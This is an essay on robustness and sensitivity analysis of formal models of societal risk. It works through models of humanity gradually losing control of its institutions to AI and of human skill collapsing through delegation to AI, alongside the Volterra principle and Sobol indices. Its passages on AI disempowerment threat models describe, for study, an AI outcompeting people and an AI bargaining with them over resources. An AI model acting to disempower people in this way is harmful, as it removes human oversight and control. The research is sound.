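# Robustness Analysis of Formal Models of Societal Risk

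## Models of societal risk and the ways their conclusions can be fragile

Robustness analysis tests whether a model's conclusion persists when its assumptions change. It matters most where experiments are impossible. Researchers cannot make societies collapse to find out why it happens, so they study simplified societies described in equations or computer code. They have used such models to argue that an epidemic could overwhelm hospitals, that limits on resources could end industrial growth and, more recently, that people who hand more and more work to artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently lose control of their own institutions. Each argument depends on many choices about numbers and equations that another modeller might reasonably have made differently. If a small change to one of those choices makes the collapse disappear, the result may reflect that choice rather than what a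 real society would do.

### The parts of a model

A formal model describes a system in mathematics or code, precisely enough that anyone can calculate what follows from it. A parameter is a number in the model that its user sets, such as the fraction of a skill that a person forgets in a month without practice. A structural assumption is a choice about the form of the equations or rules, for example that people forget faster the more they have to forget. Some philosophers of science, such as Casini and Dardashti in *How Theoretical Explorations Explain* (2016), use "sensitivity analysis" for varying the parameters and "robustness analysis" only for varying the internal structure. It is more convenient here to use "robustness analysis" for both, since a conclusion can fail under either kind of change.

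The economist Robert Solow wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions are sensitive to it, and he asked that crucial assumptions, at least, be reasonably realistic. He was criticising an earlier growth model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. As Solow later explained in his Nobel lecture, steady growth in that model requires the national saving rate to equal the capital-output ratio multiplied by the growth rate of the labour force. If an economy needs three units of capital for each unit of yearly output and its labour force grows by 2% a year, it must save exactly 6% of its income. Unemployment would grow without end if it saved 5.9%, while machines would stand idle if it saved 6.1%.

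This is a knife-edge result, meaning that it holds only if a parameter takes an exact value or an assumption holds exactly, and fails under an arbitrarily small change. Solow traced this to one assumption, that firms can never substitute capital for labour. Once he dropped it, the economy in his model could adjust to any growth rate of the labour force. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) contains a newer example. In its economic model, more AI leaves labour's share of income unchanged only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, is exactly 1.

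An equilibrium is a state that the model stays in once it gets there. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. For example, in one variant of the model in Solow's paper, an economy can settle at a low or a high level of capital per worker, with an unstable level in between. An economy that starts below the unstable level ends at the low one, and one that starts above it ends at the high one, even though the two have identical parameters.

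These examples all treat the economy as a whole. An agent-based model instead simulates many individual actors who follow rules, and the social outcome arises from their interaction. For example, a hundred simulated workers might each decide, at each step, whether to do a task or pass it to an AI.

### The argument that recent models try to make precise

In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing power, a process they called "gradual disempowerment". They argued that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because they could not run without human participation. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and officials. As AI outcompetes people in labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, institutions lose that reason to look after people. The conference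 version, *Position* (2025), adds that the same process can weaken explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice. The argument requires only incremental progress in AI, not a dramatic failure or coordinated scheming by machines.

The argument is informal, and it leaves open how much reliance is too much and what would make the loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment strictly, requiring both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control does not qualify. Several groups have built formal models of parts of the argument and reached quite different kinds of conclusions.

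### Five kinds of conclusion

A modeller may conclude that a bad state exists, that some change pushes society towards it, that a threshold lies at a given value, that society reaches the bad state by a given date, or that it does so with a given probability. These conclusions depend on different parts of a model, so they need different tests.

The most modest claim these models make is that a bad state exists. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, describes decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement settles a choice. It identifies a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The existence of this state in the model does not show that any real government is heading for it.

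Claims that a particular outcome exists usually depend more on a model's equations than on its parameter values, so testing them requires changing the equations. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner's skill and the share of tasks the learner delegates to AI. The learner ends up either fully skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant on AI, and both outcomes exist for any level of AI skill strictly between zero and perfect. But if the share of delegated tasks is fixed, the model has only one stable outcome. The second appears because learners in the model delegate more whenever AI outperforms them.

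A claim that a change pushes towards the bad state is about direction, so it is robust if the sign of the effect stays the same when the model's assumptions vary. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill outcome, and can enlarge it. Their proof doesn't require knowing where any actual learner starts. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, more AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and raises it if the elasticity is below 1, so a claim about the direction needs evidence about the elasticity.

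Thresholds need a stricter robustness check, because a threshold can exist under every assumption while its value varies widely. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models humans and AI as bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. One parameter is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human support. If the AI does not care about people and they cannot penalise it, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if independence is below a limit. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, and the limit is 0.75. If AI makes them eight times as productive, people need an eighth, and the limit is 0.875. Both figures assume that the share people need is also enough to sustain the labour and institutions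 the AI relies on. A limit exists in both cases, but a regulator who had planned around 0.75 would have the wrong value if the productivity gain turned out to be eightfold.

Predicting a date also requires speeds, in real units of time, and a starting point. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, one parameter sets how quickly learners adjust their reliance on AI. It does not affect which equilibria exist, so it is not needed to show that the low-skill outcome exists, but it must be measured to estimate how many years the decline to that outcome takes.

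A probability requires the most assumptions, because the modeller must say how likely each value of each uncertain input is, and often how likely each rival model is. One of these judgements can greatly change the result. For example, under the strict definition of permanent disempowerment, its probability is the probability that people lose meaningful influence multiplied by the probability that they can never restore it if they do. With invented figures of 30% and 20%, the result is 6%. If the second figure is 60%, which is no less defensible when nobody has data on the matter, the result is 18%.

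### A model of skill and delegation

In March 2026 Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han of Kyungpook National University published a model that makes claims of several of these kinds at once. Their paper, *The Enrichment Paradox*, is a useful test case because the model is small enough to check by hand. It has two moving quantities, human skill H and delegation D, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Two equations give their rates of change:

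dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| H | human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence) | starts near 0.8 |
| D | share of tasks people delegate to AI | starts near 0.1 |
| K | capability of the AI, on the same scale as H | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| α | rate of learning | 0.05 |
| β | rate of forgetting | 0.03 |
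| γ | how strongly people respond to the gap between AI and human skill | 0.5 |
| δ | strength of social pressure to delegate | 0.5 |
| ε | small capacity to relearn from nothing | 0.01 |

The first half of the skill equation represents learning. It includes H + ε because people build on what they already know, 1 − H because their progress slows as they approach mastery, and 1 − D because they learn only from the tasks they do themselves. The second half, βHD, represents forgetting, which grows with how much skill people have to lose and with the share of tasks they no longer practise.

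In the delegation equation, the factor K − H makes people delegate more when AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The factor D(1 − D) keeps change slow when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates. The last term, δD²(1 − D), represents social pressure, which can only increase delegation and makes each person delegate more as others do.

For an AI with K = 0.9 and the starting values in the table, skill at first rises at a rate of about 0.005 per unit of time and delegation at about 0.009, so there is no early sign of decline. But at a skill level of 0.85, forgetting outpaces learning once people delegate more than about a fifth of tasks. Skill then falls, the gap between AI and people widens, and people delegate even faster.

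Park, Kim and Han report that the equations have two stable equilibria when K is below 1. In one, people keep full skill and delegate nothing. In the other, which they call the dependency trap, people have no skill and delegate everything. The trap is stable for all positive parameter values.

Their main claim is that skill collapses abruptly once AI capability, K, passes about 0.85. They found this threshold with an agent-based version of the model, in which 100 simulated people each practise or delegate at random according to their own level of D. They ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 values of K and defined the threshold as the value at which average final skill drops most steeply. At K = 0.9, with AI that never fails, skill ended at 0.127.

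The authors also claim that the loss is nearly irreversible. Because learning builds on existing skill, people with almost none relearn very slowly, and if ε is zero they can never start. In the paper's supplement, going from zero skill to half of full competence takes roughly 2,000 time units with ε at 0.01 and all AI removed. A sensitivity analysis in the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε. The authors conclude that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

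Finally, they describe the results as robust. They varied the parameters one by one and found a threshold every time, at values of K between 0.825 and 0.925. They report that periodic AI failures, which force people to practise, left skill higher in all 20 combinations of parameters they tried, by a factor of 1.2 to 11. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, and report that it accounts for about 95% of the variation. They caution that existing evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its threshold, which remains a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

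### The critical practice share

The skill equation also yields a simple number: the smallest share of tasks people must still do themselves for lost skill to grow back. Set ε to zero, so that people cannot relearn from nothing, and take H out as a common factor:

dH/dt = H[α(1 − H)(1 − D) − βD]

When skill is very low, 1 − H is close to 1, and skill grows only if α(1 − D) exceeds βD. Write P for the share of tasks people do themselves, so that P = 1 − D. The condition becomes αP > β(1 − P), which rearranges to

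P > β/(α + β)

The right-hand side is the critical practice share. With the simulation's baseline values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, it is 0.03/0.08, or 37.5%. This follows directly from the published equation, without running the simulation. The share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so if people learned and forgot twice as fast, it would still be 37.5%.

Crossing the line restores only part of people's competence. If they hold their practice share P constant, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance, at H = 1 − β(1 − P)/(αP). At the baseline rates, skill is only 0.10 when people do 40% of tasks themselves, 0.40 when they do half, and 0.85 when they do 80%. Below the line, skill falls towards zero. Restoring ε to 0.01 changes this only a little, leaving people who do 30% of tasks themselves with a skill level of about 0.02. These figures all hold delegation fixed, but in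 the full model delegation changes according to the second equation, and it rises for as long as AI is better than people at the work.

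## What agreement among different models can show

The critical practice share of 37.5% follows from one equation for skill, and another modeller could defend a different one. People might forget more slowly as time passes, for example, or learn a little by watching an AI work. When nobody knows which equation is correct, modellers can try several and trust the conclusions that all of them support. Biologists and philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how much trust such agreement deserves.

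### Levins's proposal

The debate began with Levins (1966), who estimated in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and every simplification is false in some respect, so any result may come from the simplifications rather than from the biology in the model.

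Levins's remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, he called the shared result a "robust theorem". He summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The phrase echoes old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, according to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, a study of his work.

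One of Levins's examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model had two kinds of environment, and each type of organism did best under one condition. The second had a continuous range of environments, and a species had a fixed total amount of fitness to distribute across them. Levins used both models to find the best possible population and ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a single gene in two variants. Uncertainty led to broader tolerance in all three.

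Levins also gave an example of a fragile result. In a standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is the population size, r is the maximum growth rate and K is the number that the environment can support. Biologists had derived from it that a higher r leads to a smaller average population, because a high r speeds up recovery when the population is below K but also speeds up the crash when it is above K. Nobody had intended the second effect when defining r. Levins pointed out that the result can reverse if one adds a term, −px, for animals lost to outside predators. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 100 and p is 0.1, the population settles at 50 when r = 0.2 and at 80 when r = 0.5.

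In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond models to anything that people can detect or derive in several partly independent ways, such as with different instruments or experiments. He also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume without good evidence that their methods are independent (recounted in Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023, *Robustness analysis*).

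Michael Weisberg, another philosopher, turned the proposal into a procedure in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The modeller first checks whether several models of a phenomenon give the same result, then looks for the core, the structure that all the models share and that generates the result. Everything else is an auxiliary assumption, a simplification that makes the model solvable. The modeller then interprets the core as a real mechanism and states a robust theorem: other things equal, if the core mechanism is present, the result follows. Finally, the modeller looks for conditions under which the theorem fails.

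Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness by what the modeller changes. A result has parameter robustness if it holds when the numbers change, and structural robustness if it holds when the mechanisms in the equations change. It has representational robustness if it also appears in a different kind of model, such as a simulation of individuals instead of equations for whole populations. In the model by Park, Kim and Han, changing the forgetting rate from 0.03 to 0.04 would test parameter robustness, and writing a different equation for forgetting would test structural robustness. Their agent-based version is relevant to representational robustness, although it keeps the same rules for learning and delegation.

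### The Volterra principle

Philosophers have tested these ideas mostly on one example. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic declined, and fishery statistics showed that the share of predatory fish rose. It fell again when fishing resumed. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations, in which V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

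dP/dt = abVP − mP

Prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m. How efficiently predators catch prey is measured by a, and b is the number of new predators each captured prey supports. Both populations stay constant when the number of prey is V = m/(ab) and the number of predators is P = r/a. With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, there are 10 of each (in thousands, say).

Now suppose a pesticide kills both species at a rate of 0.2. This lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The equilibrium moves to 14 prey and 8 predators, so if the prey is an insect that damages crops, spraying has made the problem worse. Predators that die faster need more prey to keep their numbers steady. Fishing has the same effect, which is why a pause in fishing favoured predators. This result is called the Volterra principle.

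The two equations are crude because they let prey multiply without limit when there are no predators and give predators an unlimited appetite. Weisberg examined variants that correct each of these faults. The table shows the same pesticide, an extra death rate of 0.2 for both species, applied to the original model and three others. The second row adds a carrying capacity of 50, the number of prey the environment can support, by replacing rV with rV(1 − V/50). The third row keeps that limit and adds a handling time of 0.2 for each prey eaten, so each predator catches aV/(1 + 0.2aV) prey per unit of time instead of aV. The last row has no carrying capacity, and the prey's growth rate per head is 0.1V, which rises with their number.

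| Version of the model | Prey, before and after | Predators, before and after | Predators per prey, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 | 1.00 → 0.57 |
| With carrying capacity | 10 → 14 | 8 → 5.2 | 0.80 → 0.37 |
| With carrying capacity and handling time | 12.5 → 19.4 | 9.4 → 5.7 | 0.75 → 0.29 |
| With prey growth that rises with numbers | 10 → 14 | 10 → 12 | 1.00 → 0.86 |

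In the first three rows prey increase and predators decrease, so neither correction changes the direction of the effect, though the sizes differ. The sizes depend even on how the pesticide enters the equations. If it lowers r inside the carrying-capacity term instead of adding a separate death rate, predators end at 5.76 rather than 5.2.

Three of the four versions give exactly 14 prey after spraying because they share the same predator equation, which alone determines the number of prey at equilibrium. Changing how prey grow could not have altered that number. The fourth version includes handling time, which changes the predator equation, and it gives 19.4. The agreement among the other three is a small example of what Wimsatt calls illusory robustness.

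Weisberg and Reisman also recovered the principle in simulations of individual animals that meet and breed partly by chance. They stated it as a robust theorem whose core is what they called negative coupling, where more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators. In a system with this property, other things equal, a general pesticide will increase prey and decrease predators.

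*The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) shows that this wording is too broad. Its main result is a proof that spraying always lowers the ratio of predators to prey at equilibrium if the prey's growth rate per head never rises with prey numbers and each predator catches more when prey are more plentiful. If the prey's growth rate per head does rise with prey numbers, which can happen in small populations, the principle may fail even though the two species are still negatively coupled. In the last row of the table, which is such a case, predators increase from 10 to 12, contrary to the theorem as Weisberg and Reisman put it, but the ratio still falls.

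The same paper adds the caveat that an equilibrium is informative only if the populations are at or near it on average. In Volterra's original model the populations cycle forever, but their averages over a cycle equal the equilibrium values. In the last row of the table the equilibrium is unstable, so populations that start slightly away from it move further away, and there is no reason to expect 12 predators. The example therefore refutes the theorem as worded, but it does not predict what a real population would do.

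### The objection that models are not data

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins seemed to offer a way of confirming claims without observing anything. They distinguish three situations. If one of the models is known to be true and all of them imply a result, the result must be true. If every model is known to be false, their agreement proves nothing, since false models can all imply the same false conclusion. If nobody knows whether any of the models is true, the result remains unproven. Models of societies are almost always in one of the last two situations.

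In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) rejected the choice between true and false models. He argued that a useful model is partly true and partly false, and that the problem is to find out what the true part implies. He wrote C for the core and V₁, V₂ and so on for alternative sets of auxiliary assumptions. If C implies the result when combined with each V, and the list of Vs covers every admissible alternative, then C implies the result on its own. Levins described the aim as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Modellers can rarely complete the list, but the wider its range, the more confident they can be that C implies the result. They use observation to choose a plausible core and later to test its predictions.

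On this reply, agreement instead supports the link between the core and the result, and leaves open whether the core exists in the world. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend the method on the same terms. They separate substantial assumptions, which describe the causes of interest, from tractability assumptions, which serve only to make the mathematics manageable. If the result stays the same when a modeller swaps one tractability assumption for another, it probably does not depend on either. They accept that robustness analysis is no substitute for data and makes sense only if the substantial assumptions are at least reasonably realistic.

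Kuorikoski and colleagues were answering Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, who had argued in 2011 that robustness analysis helps people discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova held that some false assumptions always remain untested, and any of them might be producing the result. They cited a model of forest succession whose author had tested the assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but not several other false assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues replied that confidence comes in degrees and that one such test adds very little. They argued that demanding the removal of every false assumption amounts to demanding that the model be reality itself. They see the method as a way to cope with falsehoods that no model can avoid, not as a way to reach the truth.

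Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's other example was a well-known theorem in auction theory, which states that different types of auction raise the same expected revenue. The result holds under many changes to the model's assumptions but fails if bidders' valuations of the item depend on one another, as they often do. Kuorikoski and colleagues count this as a success for robustness analysis, since it found a false assumption that the theorem depends on. For models of societal risk, such negative findings may be the most useful, because they show researchers what they need to measure.

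Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!* (2012), raise a harder problem. A modeller has to choose a family of models before testing anything, and the tests cannot make that family more credible than it already was. Their example is weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface. Models with different spring stiffnesses might all behave alike, but this would give no reason to believe that real surfaces are frictionless. Similarly, a thousand runs of a model in which people can only lose influence to AI would not support the assumption that they can never regain it.

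### Why independence matters

Orzack and Sober's second objection was that the models in such comparisons are not independent. Rival models of the same thing cannot be logically independent, since if one is true the others are false. They must also share some assumptions to be models of the same mechanism. Orzack and Sober wrote that it is therefore always possible that "robustness simply reflects something common among the frameworks".

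Agreement among models can be much stronger evidence when the models are independent. Suppose a model gives a particular result with probability 0.9 if a claim about the world is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the claim, is then 0.9/0.3 = 3. If three such models are independent, the chance that all of them give the result is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the claim is true and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is false, so the ratio is 27. If the second and third models are copies of the first, they always give the same result as it does, so the ratio stays at 3.

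A reader who initially gave the claim a probability of 20% should raise it to 87% after three independent results, but only to 43% after three copies of the same result.

Real models fall between these extremes, and are usually closer to the copies than one might expect. Suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that an assumption common to all three models produces the result anyway, and that each model still has a 30% chance overall of giving the result. The chance that all three do so is then about 0.202, compared with 0.027 for independent models, and the likelihood ratio is only 3.6. Adding more models of the same type would hardly help. The ratio can never exceed 5, because the shared assumption alone makes all the models give the result 20% of the time when the claim is false.

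The figures of 0.9 and 0.3 are invented, and nobody could supply real ones for models of societal collapse. Researchers can measure how often a medical test is wrong by trying it on patients whose condition is known, but there is no comparable record of societies that did and did not lose control of their institutions. The calculation is still useful as a warning against treating each agreeing model as separate evidence. For example, Huang and Vishnoi's model and the one by Park, Kim and Han both assume that people delegate more when AI outperforms them, so their results are not independent.

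*The Volterra Principle Generalized* reaches a similar conclusion about Weisberg's models. A single theorem covers the original equations, the version with limited prey growth and the version with limited appetite, so the paper treats them as one type of model rather than several independent ones. A general proof can still show more than a handful of examples, because it covers infinitely many variants and identifies the features that matter. But it applies only within one mathematical framework, so it would not extend to a simulation of individual animals.

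Kuorikoski and colleagues think critics ask for the wrong kind of independence. The models should share their core, and only their false parts need to differ. In an example from economics, firms cluster in one place when transport is cheap and certain other conditions hold. Some models assume that transport costs rise in a straight line with distance, and others that part of the goods melts away in transit like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but nobody has a prior reason to think they distort the result in the same way. The result therefore probably comes from what the models share, the realistic assumption that transport costs more over longer distances. Kuorikoski and colleagues do partly share the worry about fields in which everyone uses the same framework and never questions its core.

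### What a new derivation can teach

In an account published in 2018, Jonah Schupbach treats each new model as a way to eliminate a rival explanation for the result, rather than counting models. After Volterra's first derivation, one could have suspected that the principle arose only because the prey in his model multiplied without limit. If so, the result should disappear once the model has a carrying capacity. It does not, so that explanation fails. A further model helps only if it can rule out an explanation that earlier models have not, so a hundred models with slightly different carrying capacities would add almost nothing.

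Even so, it is odd that mathematics alone should change anyone's beliefs about the link between a core and a result. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of every assumption, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience. Such a reasoner could learn nothing by deriving the Volterra principle again, since those equations always implied it. McLoone, Orzack and Sober made this objection in 2025, arguing that accounts of confirmation by robustness amount to updating beliefs on tautologies, statements true whatever the world is like.

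Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), answers that real modellers don't know, before doing the mathematics, which assumptions a result needs, but can be more or less confident about each. He proposes that deriving a result from a new combination of assumptions should raise a modeller's confidence that the result depends on each of them, while deriving it without an assumption that earlier derivations used should lower confidence that it depends on that assumption. For example, Volterra's equations assume that prey cannot hide. When later modellers let prey take cover and the principle still held, they had reason to stop suspecting that it depended on this assumption and to become more confident that it depended on the coupling between the species.

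How much modellers learn from removing an assumption depends on what they suspected beforehand. If they already knew that the assumption was irrelevant, they learn nothing by removing it. Lehtinen criticises Schupbach on this basis. Schupbach's formal proof assumes that modellers are almost certain in advance that the result will reappear in the next model, and Lehtinen argues that they could be so certain only if they expected the change to be trivial.

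Lehtinen calls the support that these rules provide non-empirical, because it concerns which conclusions follow from which assumptions. It can become empirical indirectly. Suppose that a family of climate models reproduces measured past temperatures and also projects future ones. If both results survive changes to the auxiliaries and depend on the same core, the past measurements lend some support to the projection. The projection may still be improbable, since every model might contain the same false assumption. In 2011 Wendy Parker examined what agreement among climate models could establish. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, she found the answer "disappointing", because agreement on an interesting hypothesis did not by itself show that the hypothesis was likely to be true.

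At present, researchers mostly cannot use the indirect route for the gradual loss of human control. They would need a model whose core also produces a result they can already measure, such as how quickly people lose a skill after they begin to delegate it. The measurable result and the loss of control would both have to depend on the same part of the model.

### What to write down before testing

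A robustness test can only be as clear as the claim it tests. In the table above, "spraying leaves 8 predators" fails when prey have a carrying capacity. "Spraying reduces the number of predators" still holds after that change but fails when prey growth rises with numbers. "Spraying reduces the number of predators per prey" holds under all three changes. A modeller who had written only that the pesticide "harms predators more" could choose whether to count the last case as a success or a failure.

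A robustness analysis should therefore start by stating the exact claim, including whether it concerns existence, direction or a number. The model by Park, Kim and Han, for example, yields three claims: a stable state with no skill and full delegation exists, skill falls abruptly as AI capability rises, and the fall occurs at a capability of about 0.85. If a different equation moved the threshold to 0.6, only the third claim would fail.

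A reasonable core for their model is that people delegate more when AI is better than they are, that skill grows with practice and that it decays without practice. The modeller needs evidence for these assumptions, because varying the other assumptions cannot make up for a false core.

The remaining assumptions are auxiliaries, including the exact formula by which learning slows as people approach mastery and the assumption that everyone learns and forgets at the same rates. Social pressure, which can only increase delegation in their model, is harder to classify. If the authors regard this one-way pressure as part of the mechanism, it belongs in the core and needs its own evidence. If they included it only for convenience, the result should hold without it.

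The modeller has to make that decision before running the tests. Otherwise, if the collapse disappears without social pressure, the modeller could easily move social pressure into the core and report that the theorem still holds. It is fine to learn from a test that the core is larger than expected, but the result is a narrower theorem, which applies only where social pressure exists. For each auxiliary, it also helps to write down at least one alternative that an informed critic would accept. The modeller can later use these alternatives to build a specification grid and run every defensible combination instead of a chosen few.

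## Varying the numbers with parameter sweeps and global sensitivity analysis

After writing down the claim and the core of the model, a modeller can start by varying the numbers, which are the easiest assumptions to change. A parameter sweep runs the model many times with different values and checks whether the claim still holds. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the output varies when the inputs do, from sensitivity analysis, which works out which inputs are responsible. A modeller usually needs both, because knowing which input drives the output matters little if the output hardly varies.

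### Why changing one number at a time misleads

The simplest sweep, one-at-a-time analysis, changes a single parameter and keeps the others at their baseline values. It is popular because any change in the output must come from that parameter. But it only covers cases in which the modeller is wrong about a single number, and nearly all the numbers in a model of a society are uncertain.

The critical practice share, β/(α + β), is a simple example. It is 37.5% at the baseline rates of learning and forgetting. Park and colleagues tested learning rates from 0.02 to 0.10 and forgetting rates from 0.01 to 0.10. Those ranges give the following results:

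| What varies | Lowest practice share | Highest practice share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate only | 23% | 60% |
| Forgetting rate only | 17% | 67% |
| Both | 9% | 83% |

Varying the learning and forgetting rates separately gives a range of 17% to 67% for the share of tasks people need to do themselves. Varying them together widens the range to between 9%, if people learn quickly and forget slowly, and 83%, if they learn slowly and forget quickly. Adding together the changes from the separate sweeps would overstate the range, at 2% to 89%.

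One-at-a-time analysis also misses interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, the supplement to the same paper reports the ratio of final skill when the AI fails 20% of the time to final skill when it never fails. With a forgetting rate of 0.03 and an AI that can do 70% of tasks, the ratio is 2.6. Raising the forgetting rate alone to 0.10 adds 4.6, and raising the share of tasks the AI can do alone to 90% adds 1.6. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give a ratio of 8.8, but the simulations gave 11.0.

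The authors could find this interaction because they varied the two inputs together. When they tested their capability threshold of about 0.85, they varied only one parameter at a time. According to a note in the supplement, the resulting ranges come from an earlier sweep around different baseline values. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) points out that a local analysis describes only the area around one chosen point. The ranges around the current baseline may therefore differ.

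The number of untested combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) showed this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If three inputs each have a range of length 1, their possible combinations fill a cube. Starting from the centre and moving one input to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. Every point the analysis can reach lies within a ball that just touches the faces. The ball has a radius of ½ and a volume of π/6, so it fills 52% of the cube. With 10 inputs, the corresponding ball fills only 0.25% of the space. Even this figure overstates the coverage, according to *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, because one-at-a-time points form only a thin cross inside the ball.

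Even with this geometry, a model may do nothing unusual in the corners. If the output is a straight-line function of the inputs, with no interactions, a modeller can calculate the output in the corners from the separate sweeps. But Saltelli and colleagues could confirm such a relationship for only about 7% of the models they surveyed.

### Setting up a global analysis

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together. The modeller first chooses an output that matches the claim being tested, because the inputs that matter for one output may not matter for another. For example, Park and colleagues recommend that people do 20% of tasks without AI, so a relevant output is whether 20% is enough for lost skill to grow back, recorded as yes or no, rather than average skill after 200 steps.

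The next step is to list the inputs and give each a range. Any input the modeller leaves off the list stays untested, however many runs follow. The ranges should come from evidence where it exists. For example, *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), which also models how people lose skills to tools, takes its rate of skill loss from a meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 studies. Park and colleagues fitted forgetting rates to several sets of data and got 0.047 per session for students using GPT-4, 0.02 per week for doctors using AI in colonoscopies and 0.002 per month for airline pilots. A modeller has to convert such figures to a common unit of time before using them to set a range. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for pilots and for PISA scores, 0.002 and 0.004, both fall below the range they tested, 0.01 to 0.10.

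Inputs may also depend on each other. If the skills that people learn quickly are also the ones they forget quickly, then fast learning rarely occurs with slow forgetting, and practice shares near 9% or 83% are unlikely. In the extreme case where the forgetting rate is always 0.6 times the learning rate, the practice share is 37.5% at any learning rate. Sampling the rates independently would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

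Dependence between inputs is harder to handle when some inputs exist only under certain choices. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farm model in which the date of a second round of fertiliser is undefined if the farmer fertilises only once. Standard methods assume that every input always has a value and that all inputs are independent. Filling in dummy values for the missing inputs can hide the influence of the choice itself, so the paper presents a method that follows the tree of decisions.

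The modeller then draws combinations of inputs and runs the model on each. A complete grid is rarely practical, since 10 inputs with five values each would need 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, runs. Random sampling needs far fewer runs but leaves gaps and clumps. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, describe quasi-random sampling as a widely recommended alternative, in which each new point depends on where the earlier ones fell, so the sample covers the space more evenly.

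### Morris screening

If a model has dozens of inputs, it helps to find out with few runs which ones can be ignored. The statistician Max Morris published a method for this in 1991. It starts from a random combination of inputs, changes one input by a fixed step, and divides the change in the output by the size of the step to get that input's elementary effect. It then changes a second input without resetting the first, and continues until every input has changed once. With k inputs, each path takes k + 1 runs, so 20 paths from random starting points take 220 runs for a model with 10 inputs.

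Each input now has 20 elementary effects, measured in different parts of the space. If their average size is close to zero, the input probably doesn't matter. If they vary a lot, the input has a curved effect or interacts with others, but the variation doesn't show which.

The function Y = X₁·X₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows why the starting points should vary. If modellers start at the centre, where both inputs are 0, and change one input at a time, neither appears to have any effect because the product stays at 0. From other starting points, the elementary effect of X₁ equals X₂, which is positive in half of the space and negative in the other half. The plain average of these effects is 0, but their average size is 0.5, so modellers usually average the absolute values.

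### Sobol indices

Morris screening ranks inputs, but it doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty each one causes. In 1993 the mathematician Ilya Sobol proposed a way to do that by dividing up the variance of the output. The first-order index of an input X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i has a given value and everything else varies. If this average changes a lot as X_i changes, the index is high. The index is also the fraction by which learning the true value of X_i would reduce the output variance, on average. An input with a high first-order index is therefore a good candidate for further measurement.

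The total index adds all the interactions in which the input takes part:

ST_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs but X_i]) / Var(Y)

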